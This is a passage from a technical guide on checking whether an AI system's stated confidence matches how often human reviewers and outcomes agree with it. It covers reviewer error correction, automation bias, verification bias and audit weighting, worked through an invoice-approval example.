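Many systems state 90 percent or more for most cases. This is partly justified, since a system that is usually right should usually be confident. A softmax also bunches confidence near 100 percent, because doubling the raw score from 3.5 to 7 raises confidence only from 97 to 99.9 percent. Verbalized confidence bunches at round numbers because language models learn from human writing, in which people often round. On LifeEval, 91 percent of the chat models' figures and 61 percent of the reasoning models' were multiples of 5, compared with fewer than 1 percent of token probabilities in the same study. Michael and colleagues also suggest that training on human ratings may raise confidence if raters prefer assured answers.

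Bunching varies widely between models. Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7 percent of Cacioli's trivia questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly stated values near 25 percent or above 80 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range.

Fixed bands work badly when confidence values are bunched, because most cases fall into one band. Suppose the 6,000 invoices in the assistant's top band have only three confidence values: 3,000 at 95 percent, 1,500 at 98 and 1,500 at 100. A larger review finds agreement rates of 89, 96 and 98 percent, respectively. The band's average is still 93 percent, but the invoices at 95 percent account for 330 of the 420 recommendations that reviewers would reject. If the company skipped review only at 98 percent and above, it would still save half of the band's reviews and would let through only 90 of the 420.

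Equal-count bands would have exposed this, although the ties here allow only roughly equal groups:

| Confidence band | Mean stated confidence | Issued | Agreement rate | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98–100% | 99% | 3,000 | 97% | +2 points |
| 95% | 95% | 3,000 | 89% | +6 points |
| 85–94% | 90% | 2,500 | 84% | +6 points |
| 50–84% | 72% | 1,500 | 73% | −1 point |

The new bands show the problem at 95 percent but hide another at the low end. The old 50–69 percent band had a gap of −6 points, which almost disappears when the new bands combine its 500 invoices with the 1,000 above them. When stated confidences are bunched, an operator can avoid this by keeping the fixed bands at the low end and splitting only the top one, with a separate band for any value that covers a large share of cases. Michael and colleagues similarly used ten bands of equal width, plus one for a stated confidence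 of exactly 1.

If the assistant stated 95 percent confidence on all 6,000 invoices, the operator would need a second signal to divide them into groups, such as token probabilities, agreement among repeated runs or the type of customer.

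## What a reviewer's agreement measures

Because a calibration gap mixes the assistant's errors with the reviewers', an operator can separate the two only if it treats the reviewer as a measuring instrument with its own error rates, as a doctor treats a blood test. Let a be the share of recommendations in a band that are right, s the chance that a reviewer accepts a right recommendation, and t the chance that a reviewer rejects a wrong one. In these terms,

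agreement rate = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − t)

If the top band's 97 percent is exactly accurate, an s of 0.95 and a t of 0.80 give an agreement rate of 92.75 percent, which is enough to account for the band's gap of +4 points.

With these error rates, reviewers' mistakes cancel out when 80 percent of recommendations are right, because out of every 100 they wrongly reject four and wrongly accept four. Above 80 percent, the agreement rate is lower than the share of right recommendations, and below 80 percent it is higher. A perfectly calibrated assistant would therefore look overconfident in its high bands and underconfident in its low ones, much as the invoice assistant does.

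### Correcting for reviewer error

Solving the formula for a gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how many people have a disease when the test for it sometimes errs:

a = (agreement rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

With s = 0.95 and t = 0.80, the invoice table changes as follows.

| Mean stated confidence | Agreement expected if that confidence were accurate | Observed agreement | Corrected share right | Corrected gap |
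|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 92.8% | 93% | 97.3% | −0.3 points |
| 90% | 87.5% | 84% | 85.3% | +4.7 points |
| 78% | 78.5% | 76% | 74.7% | +3.3 points |
| 60% | 65.0% | 66% | 61.3% | −1.3 points |

The gap in the top band disappears, but most of the gap in the 85–94 percent band remains. If these error rates are right, the company can trust a stated confidence of 97 percent but should be wary of one of 90 percent.

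To estimate s and t, the operator needs cases with known answers. A senior accountant can determine the right answers for a set of past invoices, with the full paperwork and no time limit. Ordinary reviewers then judge the same invoices under their usual conditions, without knowing they are being tested. The share of right recommendations they accept estimates s, and the share of wrong ones they reject estimates t. A random draw of 100 top-band invoices would contain only about three wrong recommendations, so the operator has to look for wrong ones deliberately, for example among successful appeals.

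The correction divides by s + t − 1, so it magnifies errors. If reviewers accept wrong recommendations as often as right ones, the divisor is zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the verdicts then carry no information about the true rate. In the top band, the result depends mostly on s. With 93 percent agreement, an s of 0.95 gives 97.3 percent right, 0.97 gives 94.8 percent, and 0.93 gives 100 percent. A lower s gives an impossible figure above 100 percent. With s at 0.95, changing t from 0.6 to 1 only moves the result from 96.4 to 97.9 percent, because the band contains few wrong recommendations to misjudge. Estimating s to within two points either way takes about 450 adjudicated right recommendations, so a small company may be unable to tell whether a four-point gap is real.

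*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the confidence interval Rogan and Gladen proposed is known to perform poorly, and that several common alternatives treat s and t as exactly known. An operator that measured s and t on a few dozen cases and used one of these alternatives would report a margin of error that is far too small.

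Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Alarms to Probabilities*, tested a reviewer in this way at a factory that screens refrigerator compressors by their vibration. The reviewer judged 50 unlabelled recordings, 25 from compressors with planted faults and 25 from sound ones. The reviewer called ten "undecidable" and, among the other 40, caught 19 of 21 faults but cleared only 8 of 19 sound compressors, which gives s = 0.905 and t = 0.421.

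These values cannot go straight into the formula. A reviewer with a t of 0.421 would confirm 58 percent of false alarms, but the review confirmed only 25 percent of all the system's high-risk alarms, so the corrected share of real faults would be below zero. Feng and colleagues chose the hardest type of recording for their test, so the reviewer presumably did better on ordinary alarms. They corrected each group of alarms separately because the difficulty varied between groups. In the raw verdicts, low-risk alarms contained slightly more faults than high-risk alarms. After the correction, high-risk alarms contained more, as expected. This order held in 95 percent of resampled versions of the data, or 83 percent when whole test campaigns were resampled together. An invoice operator would likewise need separate values of s and t for easy and hard invoices.

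### How seeing the recommendation changes the verdict

The values of s and t also depend on what the reviewer sees. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly. Anchoring is the tendency to keep later judgements close to the first figure or answer seen. Both make a reviewer more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it is right or wrong, so s rises and t falls.

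This can hide overconfidence. Suppose the assistant states 97 percent confidence for its top band, but only 90 percent of those recommendations are right. Reviewers who work from the invoice alone, with an s of 0.95 and a t of 0.80, agree with 87.5 percent, which exposes the overconfidence. If seeing "pay, 97%" changes s to 0.99 and t to 0.30, they agree with 96.1 percent, and the assistant looks well calibrated.

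*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much people's agreement with GPT-4 rises when they see its suggestions. In a preregistered experiment, 410 crowdworkers labelled 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York by theme, with five people per excerpt. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and others worked unaided. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose only 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, the figure was between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the interface presented them. If GPT-4 had stated 85 percent confidence in each label, it would have appeared 45 points overconfident when checked against the unaided workers and well calibrated when checked against the aided ones.

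GPT-4's F1 score rose accordingly, from 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels to 0.79 against the aided workers'. F1 combines the share of GPT-4's labels that matched the workers' with the share of the workers' labels that GPT-4 found. The task was subjective, so some workers may have accepted a suggested label because it drew their attention to a theme they had missed. Accountants who check invoices against a purchase order have firmer grounds for disagreeing with a suggestion, so the effect of suggestions on them is probably smaller.

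Experts are also susceptible, but less so. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on screen. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in about 7 percent of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The AI's figure had almost as much weight in their final answers as their own first estimate. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

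Deference affects measured calibration most when it rises with the stated confidence. In the extreme case, a reviewer who accepts each recommendation with a probability equal to the displayed confidence would make any assistant look perfectly calibrated. The real effect seems to be much weaker. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, reports figures from an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which 1,994 laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. The model was right 80 percent of the time, but the experimenters told different groups different accuracies. Agreement with the model was about 75 percent among people told it was 60 percent accurate and about 82 percent among those told it was 95 percent accurate, so a 35-point rise in claimed accuracy raised agreement by only about 7 points. The claimed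 accuracy described the model as a whole, and a confidence stated for each case could have a different effect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI partner, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer.

Disagreement often takes more work than agreement, which also lowers t. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. They corrected fewer of the wrong annotations when a correction took extra effort. In medicine, disagreeing can be much harder. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a doctor who believes a thyroid nodule is harmless when an AI tool flags it as suspicious. To overrule the tool, the doctor has to document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the tool was right. An invoice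 screen with a single "confirm" button and a four-field form for refusals creates a smaller imbalance of the same kind. The operator can remove it by requiring the same number of clicks to confirm or refuse.

Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't solve the problem, because the AI can influence their confidence too. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people diagnosing themselves with an AI's help, agreement from the AI raised their confidence by 0.96 points on the study's scale, while disagreement lowered it by only 0.09. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the confidence that the AI displays. A reviewer who says "I'm 95 percent sure" after seeing the AI display 97 percent may be repeating the AI's confidence.

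### Evidence that reviewers resist

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found evidence of automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on work that matched their jobs. The studies that did find it among experts doing such work found much weaker evidence.

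The best evidence of resistance comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline staff see a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call and decide whether to investigate. The highest-risk calls are flagged "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop one. For some time after the 2016 launch, the fault fed the model wrong inputs, so staff saw the wrong score for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculates the scores and compares them with the staff's decisions.

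The staff investigated 66 percent of all calls that displayed the flag and 57 percent of those that displayed it by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff could do this because they heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned the job before the tool existed.

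The study shows that trained people with independent information do not simply follow a score, but that resisting wrong scores does not make their decisions a precise test of the scores. Staff investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged calls, a rate only nine percentage points below that for flagged calls in general. If an invoice reviewer's acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations were that close, the divisor in the correction would be around 0.1 and the corrected rate would be useless. The comparison is loose because staff were deciding whether to investigate a family, not whether the score was right.

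An agreement rate alone does not measure how far the system influenced the people who agreed. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81 percent of cases, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied considerably between the studies. To measure influence, an operator has to record the reviewer's decision before showing the recommendation, then count how often the reviewer changes it and how often the change improves it.

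### Four ways to get better verdicts

| Method | What it fixes | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind review | Anchoring on the recommendation and on its confidence | Reviewers' own mistakes | A full decision on every case, without the assistant's help |
| Hidden confidence | Deference that rises with the displayed figure | Anchoring on the recommendation | Almost nothing to run, but reviewers lose a cue about which cases need care |
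| Double review | One reviewer's slips | Mistakes that both reviewers make | Twice the time, plus someone to settle splits |
| Planted known-answer cases | Ignorance of s and t, which the operator can now measure | The errors themselves | Preparing realistic cases and having reviewers judge them |

Blind review is the best choice for measuring calibration, and it may take less extra time than operators expect. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, unaided workers spent 54 seconds on each excerpt and those with GPT-4's suggestions spent between 66 and 79, although the aided workers also had to rate the suggestions. Bookkeepers who confirm most entries with one click would surely be slower if they worked blind, and they might make more mistakes, as the pathologists did without the AI. A sensible arrangement is for reviewers to work blind on a random sample, used only for measurement, and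 see the AI's recommendations in their daily work.

Hiding the confidence while showing the recommendation is easy, but the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. If displayed confidence has as little effect as *AI, Take the Wheel* suggests, hiding it will change little. Hiding it may also do harm. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people who could see the AI's confidence followed its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants predicted from the AI's confidence alone whether its answer was right, and they improved with practice even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. An experienced reviewer may therefore already discount an overconfident assistant's 97 percent, and could not apply that knowledge if the operator hid the figure.

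Double review works well against lapses of attention. If each of two reviewers accepts a wrong recommendation 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both accept it only 4 percent of the time. But if both misread the same clause in a contract, the second review doesn't catch the error. When two of the compressor factory's detectors raised an alarm together, only 21 percent of the alarms were real, because both detectors reacted to the same bursts of background noise. For a different detector on its own, 40 percent of the alarms were real.

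Of these methods, only planted cases measure s and t directly. The planted invoices must look ordinary, since reviewers who recognize a test will take more care than usual. The operator can also randomly vary the confidence displayed on them. If reviewers catch 80 percent of planted errors shown with 60 percent confidence but only 50 percent of those shown with 97 percent confidence, the displayed figure is affecting their verdicts, and the 30-point gap measures the effect.

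### Chance-corrected agreement

Operators who use double review often summarize the results with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each accept 93 of the same 100 invoices and reach the same verdict on 94. If each had accepted invoices at random at that rate, they would have agreed on about 87 percent (0.93² + 0.07²). Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.94 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or 0.54. The raw 94 percent looks much better because nearly all the invoices are acceptable, so even two careless reviewers would usually agree.

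Kappa is calculated without the assistant's stated confidence, so it cannot measure calibration. Kappa between the assistant's recommendations and a blind reviewer's decisions is the same whether the assistant stated 60 percent confidence on every invoice or 99 percent. A high kappa also does not prove that the reviewers are accurate. In the New York experiment, all five workers chose only 8 percent of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, but 38 percent when the interface highlighted those labels in advance. Schroeder and colleagues warn that shared suggestions raise measures of reliability in this way. A low kappa among reviewers who worked blind is more useful, because the operator then knows that they apply different rules or that the cases have no clear answer.

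### When reviewers disagree with each other

Suppose 70 percent of a company's reviewers would pay an invoice for a client dinner and 30 percent would refuse. The assistant recommends paying and states 70 percent confidence. A reviewer picked at random will agree with it 70 percent of the time. A majority of three reviewers will agree 78 percent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), and a majority of five 84 percent. Over many such invoices, the size of the panel alone would determine whether the assistant looked perfectly calibrated, 8 points underconfident or 14 points underconfident.

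In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) constructed an ideal classifier for about 1,500 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the classifier's probabilities were exactly the shares of people who chose each answer. Its top answer always matched the majority, so its accuracy was 100 percent, but its confidence was lower wherever people disagreed. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained for the task. The effect is unusually large because the pairs had been selected for disagreement, but the same problem arises wherever people differ.

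Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the people's votes case by case. Their measure, DistCE, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two across all possible answers. If the assistant states 97 percent for paying and 70 percent of reviewers would pay, the distance is 0.27. When they rescaled RoBERTa's probabilities, its ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average DistCE fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Rescaling made the model look well calibrated against the majority but only slightly improved its predictions of how people would split. But DistCE needs many votes on each case, which few operators can afford to collect.

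The objection applies to majority votes, not to agreement rates in general. If one randomly chosen reviewer checks each case, the ideal classifier is perfectly calibrated, because when it states 70 percent, 70 percent of those reviewers agree. The invoice table uses single verdicts, so it avoids the problem. An operator that moves from single review to double review with a tie-breaker will introduce the problem, and can expect the calibration gaps to shift even if the assistant has not changed.

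A more basic reply to Baan and colleagues is that a vote share is not a probability of being right. Suppose the company's policy forbids paying for alcohol, the dinner bill includes wine, and only 30 percent of reviewers know the rule. The vote share for paying is 70 percent, but the right answer is to refuse, so a model that predicted the vote perfectly would be wrong about the invoice. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, make a related distinction with a coin that lands heads more often than tails. Someone trying to guess each toss correctly should always say heads, while someone trying to imitate the sequence should say heads only as often as it comes up. They argue that a probability suited to one task is wrong for the other, and that people often confuse the two when they read probabilities from language models. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but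 the distinction also applies to invoices.

Even when a question has one right answer, it is difficult to turn votes into a probability that a given answer is right. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested several methods on 39 sets of human annotations. The simplest treats the vote share as the probability, so seven votes out of ten count as 70 percent. It was underconfident, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.0 points. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each annotator's error rates from the votes and gives reliable annotators more weight. It was overconfident, with an ECE of 13.6 points.

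Vote shares tend to understate how likely the majority is to be right. If each of eleven reviewers is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 92 percent of the time, but on average only 70 percent of them vote for the right answer. Singer and colleagues prove that, as panels grow, vote shares can become calibrated only if annotators are almost never wrong. Their proof assumes that annotators err independently once the true answer is fixed, which they name as a limitation. The wine example violates this assumption because most reviewers are wrong for the same reason, so a larger panel would be more likely to choose the wrong answer.

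The right measure depends on the question. If the company has no rule about client dinners and wants to do what its reviewers would generally accept, the vote share is the right target. If a rule or a fact settles the matter, the operator should have someone who knows it decide the split cases. In both situations, disagreement is a good reason to keep a person involved. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that estimates how a crowd would vote on each case and withholds the model's answer when the model's probabilities are far from that estimate. The method did better than existing ones on sentence pairs and about as well on hate speech. However, training the crowd estimate required either about 100 votes on each of a few thousand cases or annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 cases.

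### Agreement and outcomes

Outcomes can show whether a recommendation was right without a reviewer's opinion. *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026) compares doctors' agreement with patient outcomes in a group of hospitals where a model alerts doctors to patients at high risk of dying. Doctors responded to 1,830 alerts between 2020 and 2024 and agreed with 84 percent of them. Their agreement predicted death within 30 days only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC between about 0.55 and 0.57. Raising the model's alert threshold from 25 to 50 percent worked about as well. Doctors agreed with alerts for more of the patients who later died than the higher threshold identified, but also for more who survived.

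Agreement better predicted what the doctors did next. When they agreed, they were much more likely to document a conversation about the patient's wishes or refer the patient to palliative care. The study has not yet passed peer review, and all the patients had high scores, which makes it hard for any signal to separate them further. It still illustrates why an 84 percent agreement rate cannot be compared with a stated risk. A doctor can agree that a patient with a 30 percent risk of death deserves an alert without predicting that the patient will die.

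Outcomes are the better measure when the stated confidence refers to an event that happens whatever the operator decides, such as rain or a patient's test result. They are less reliable when the recommendation affects what happens or what becomes known. A supplier will complain if the company wrongly refuses its invoice but may keep quiet if it is paid twice, so the assistant's wrongful payments often go unnoticed. The child-welfare data have a similar limit. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those with underestimated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others, which suggests the staff were right to override the scores. But nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the calls the staff dropped. Many outcomes also aren't known until months later.

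Agreement is the better measure when the question is a matter of judgement that no later event will settle, or when the operator wants to predict how much correction work its reviewers will have. The company will have reviewers' verdicts on many recommendations but outcomes for only a few, and it can use those outcomes to check the reviewers. Suppose an audit of reviewed invoices finds 40 that the assistant wrongly recommended paying, and that reviewers had accepted 12 of those recommendations. That puts t at 0.70 instead of the assumed 0.80, and the corrected share of right recommendations in the top band falls from 97.3 to 96.9 percent.

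## Which recommendations get reviewed

Correcting for reviewers' mistakes helps little if the invoices they checked differ from the ones nobody checked. The company in the example reviews 100 invoices from every confidence band. Many operators would instead have reviewers check the cases most likely to be wrong. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools in regulated firms, assumes that a reviewer does this by starting with the least confident outputs.

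Suppose the company checks all 4,000 invoices with a stated confidence below 95 percent and none of the 6,000 above. Reviewers accept 3,190. The overall agreement rate could then be anywhere from 31.9 percent, if they would have rejected all 6,000 unchecked ones, to 91.9 percent, if they would have accepted them all. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives limits of this kind for any partial review. Further checks below 95 percent cannot narrow the range. Trusting the assistant's 97 percent would narrow it, but the company wants to test that figure.

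Unchecked cases can contain most of the errors that matter. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports an audit of 350 LinkedIn records, some flagged by a Qwen language model and some not. People found 8 records that the model had flagged wrongly and 62 that it should have flagged. Checking only the flagged records would have missed all 62, which caused an estimated 91 percent of the bias in the resulting analysis.

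### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result influences who receives the definitive check. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so little is known about how many men below it have cancer. This makes the test appear to miss fewer cancers than it does. A review cited in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* found the bias in 54 percent of 112 studies in major medical journals.

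Reviewing some cases from every band doesn't remove the bias if people choose those cases because they look wrong. A band's agreement rate is unbiased only if, within the band, a recommendation's chance of review is unrelated to whether it is right. Since reviewers make mistakes, the chance must also be unrelated to the verdict they would give. Let g be the agreement rate if reviewers checked the whole band, and suppose a recommendation they would reject is k times as likely to reach them as one they would accept. Then

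observed agreement rate = g / (g + k(1 − g))

When k is 1, the observed rate equals g. In the top band, where g is 93 percent, a k of 2 lowers the observed rate to 87 percent and a k of 5 lowers it to 73 percent. A supervisor who is good at spotting odd invoices would therefore make the assistant look 24 points overconfident when the true gap is 4. Reviewing more invoices chosen in the same way would not correct this error.

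A random audit meets the condition because selection doesn't depend on anything about the invoice. But if reviewers can skip cases, they may set aside long contracts and finish the simple bills, and the completed reviews will no longer be a random sample. The operator should therefore require a verdict or a recorded "cannot tell" for every invoice drawn.

Appeals fail the condition badly. Suppose the assistant recommends refusing 500 of the 2,500 invoices in the 85–94 percent band, the company follows all its recommendations, and 84 percent of both the refusals and the payments are right. Suppliers appeal 48 of the 80 wrong refusals and 21 of the 420 right ones. Only 21 of the 69 appealed recommendations, or 30 percent, were right, which makes the assistant look 60 points overconfident. If the company instead counts every recommendation as right unless an appeal succeeds, it finds 48 errors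 in 2,500, or 98 percent right, which makes the assistant look 8 points underconfident. Neither method counts the 320 wrong payments as errors, because no supplier appealed them.

Counting a recommendation as correct because nobody appealed it is a weaker check than reviewing it. When some cases get a different check from others, radiologists call it differential verification. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them received an angiogram, the definitive test for a blocked artery. For the other 74, researchers relied on finding no later evidence of a blockage. That is better evidence than a supplier's failure to appeal, because a patient with an untreated blockage is likely to fall ill.

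### Random audits and weights

The remedy is for the operator to draw a random sample from every band, record the probability of selecting each case, and weight each verdict by the inverse of that probability. A case selected with probability 1/60 counts as 60 cases.

| Confidence band | Issued | Reviewed | Selection probability | Weight | Agreed | Agreed × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 6,000 | 100 | 1/60 | 60 | 93 | 5,580 |
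| 85–94% | 2,500 | 100 | 1/25 | 25 | 84 | 2,100 |
| 70–84% | 1,000 | 100 | 1/10 | 10 | 76 | 760 |
| 50–69% | 500 | 100 | 1/5 | 5 | 66 | 330 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | | | 319 | 8,770 |

The raw agreement rate is 319 out of 400, or 79.75 percent, and the weighted rate is 8,770 out of 10,000, or 87.7 percent. Mean stated confidence must be weighted the same way, which raises it from 81.25 to 91.5 percent. This is why the average gap given earlier is +1.5 points unweighted and +3.8 weighted. Weighting doesn't change the figures within a band, because all cases in a band have the same weight.

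This estimate does not require the stated confidence to be accurate. Choi and colleagues point out that confidence only sorts the cases into bands, and the random draw within each band makes the result valid. Without that draw, 319 acceptances among 10,000 invoices would show only that the overall rate lies between 3.2 and 99.2 percent.

Weighting also lets a company keep its directed reviews. Suppose a duplicate detector flags 200 of the 1,000 invoices in the 70–84 percent band. Reviewers check all 200 and accept 100, then check a random 80 of the other 800 and accept 66. The raw acceptance rate is 166 out of 280, or 59 percent. Each flagged invoice gets a weight of 1, and each of the 80 randomly chosen invoices gets a weight of 10 because it represents 10 unflagged ones. The weighted total is 100 + 660 = 760 accepted out of 1,000, which matches the band's true rate of 76 percent.

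Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, build a review policy on this idea. Experts check every decision below a confidence threshold and a random fraction of the rest, and the operator weights each error found by the inverse of its selection probability. The threshold moves as experts find errors. They prove that the share of errors escaping review stays near a chosen target, no matter how inaccurate the confidence is, but they assume the expert is always right. Their bound is also looser when spot checks are rare. With one check in 60 and the example's 1,230 rejectable recommendations a month, one term of the bound allows a deviation of 5 percentage points from the target after a month and 0.4 after a year.

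An operator should record the selection probability at the time of selection, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) simulated a prediction task in which only some cases received a test. Weights estimated from the recorded feature alone made no difference to the model's performance, because that feature did not capture why cases were tested. Weights based on the true testing probabilities restored the model's ability to rank cases (AUROC 0.638). If a supervisor pulls invoices on a hunch, the selection probability likewise can't be recovered from the log. Those reviews may still catch errors, but the operator should leave them out of the calibration table.

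Weighting cannot correct for a band with a selection probability of zero. Very small probabilities produce large weights, and *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns that large weights make estimates unstable. If the company checked only ten invoices in the top band, each would count as 600 invoices, and a single rejection would move the overall agreement rate by 6 points.

Medicine has the same problem. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains the standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, which applies the disease rate among checked patients to unchecked patients with the same test result. But the simulation study that gave the PSA example found such corrections inadequate when the test misses few cases. In a band where reviewers reject 7 percent, a sample of 20 has almost a one-in-four chance of containing no rejections, and weighting cannot make up for errors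 missing from the sample.

### Dividing a fixed number of reviews

With 400 reviews a month, the company can give each band the same number, divide them in proportion to volume, or send more to the bands where verdicts vary most. The last method, Neyman allocation, gives each band a share proportional to

(band's share of cases) × √(agreement rate × (1 − agreement rate))

The square root is largest at 50 percent agreement, so large bands with many errors get the most reviews. The table shows each method's standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate. These figures leave out the small gain in precision from reviewing a sizeable part of a band.

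| Allocation | Reviews per band, highest confidence first | Standard error, all cases | Standard error, top band | Standard error, bottom band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 1.85 points | 2.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Proportional | 240, 100, 40, 20 | 1.60 points | 1.6 points | 10.6 points |
| Error-directed (Neyman) | 197, 118, 55, 30 | 1.56 points | 1.8 points | 8.6 points |

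Proportional allocation is nearly as good as the error-directed method for estimating the overall rate, and it doesn't require knowing the error rates in advance. Choi and colleagues found the same when they simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points for equal allocation, 2.46 for proportional and 2.41 for Neyman. Equal allocation did much worse there than on the invoices because most of GPT-5.5's answers fell into a few confidence groups, so equal allocation put most of the labels in the groups with few answers.

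A review sample has uses besides estimating the overall rate. Equal allocation measures the bottom band more than twice as precisely as proportional allocation, which matters to a company that wants to know whether the −6 gap there is real. A company deciding whether the top band can skip review should put extra reviews in that band. Those reviews catch fewer errors than directed review does, since 100 reviews in the top band catch about 7 errors, compared with 34 in the bottom band.

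Some important kinds of case are rare in every band. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a workload in which 2 percent of items are defects. A proportional sample of 100 items contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. If the sample has 40 defects, missing one changes the rate by 2.5 points, but the operator has to reweight the results to describe the workload.

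Error-directed allocation depends on agreement rates that are unknown at the start. Choi and colleagues therefore begin with ten random reviews per band and use the results to divide the remaining reviews among the bands. They add half an agreement and half a disagreement to each band's first results. Ten agreements out of ten then count as 95 percent rather than 100, so the band still gets further reviews.

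The operator shouldn't simply pool the two rounds, because the pooled agreement rate will be too high on average. If the first ten top-band invoices happen to contain no errors, the band gets fewer further reviews, and those ten results keep a large influence on the average. An unlucky start leads to more reviews, which dilute its effect. Choi and colleagues avoid this bias by using the first-round results only for the invoices reviewed in that round and estimating the rate for all the remaining invoices from the second round.

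### Outcomes that arrive late

When the company uses outcomes instead of verdicts, it can check only the recommendations whose outcomes are already known. Suppose it issues 1,000 top-band recommendations in March, and 930 are right. Reconciliation with suppliers' statements settles simple invoices quickly, while disputes take months. After four weeks, the company has outcomes for 800 of the right recommendations and only 14 of the wrong ones, so 98.3 percent of the settled cases are right. By the end of the summer, when the rest have settled, the figure has fallen to 93 percent.

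A chart of all settled cases by month of issue would show a trend even if the assistant's accuracy had not changed. The most recent weeks would always look best if confirmations arrived faster than errors surfaced, and worst if errors surfaced faster, as they do when suppliers appeal within days.

To see real changes, the operator should compare recommendations at the same age, such as March's and April's, each as they stood four weeks after issue. If the figure is 98.3 percent for March and 96.5 percent for April, something has probably changed, although both figures overstate the final accuracy. The log must keep the date of each outcome for this comparison, because an old case's current status does not show what the company knew at four weeks.

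The comparison also assumes that cases settle at the same speed. If the company hires two people to handle disputes in April, wrong recommendations will surface sooner and April's accuracy will look worse. The operator can check for this by comparing the share of each month's cases settled at each age. An operator that needs to know the accuracy itself, rather than whether it is changing, has to wait or have an accountant decide a random sample of the unsettled invoices. Until then, March's accuracy could be anywhere between 80 and 98.6 percent, depending on the 186 open cases. Some cases never settle, and the accountant's sample is the only remedy for those.

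### Accuracy estimates that use no verdicts

Some monitoring software estimates accuracy without waiting for outcomes or reviewers. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) analyse the simplest method, which uses the mean stated confidence as the estimate. They prove that this estimate is right on average if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that recommendations at each confidence level p are right a share p of the time. The share right overall is then the average of p. The same assumption makes it possible to estimate other measures, such as the number of errors in each confidence band. NannyML, an open-source monitoring library whose developers include two of the paper's authors, includes a version called confidence-based performance estimation.

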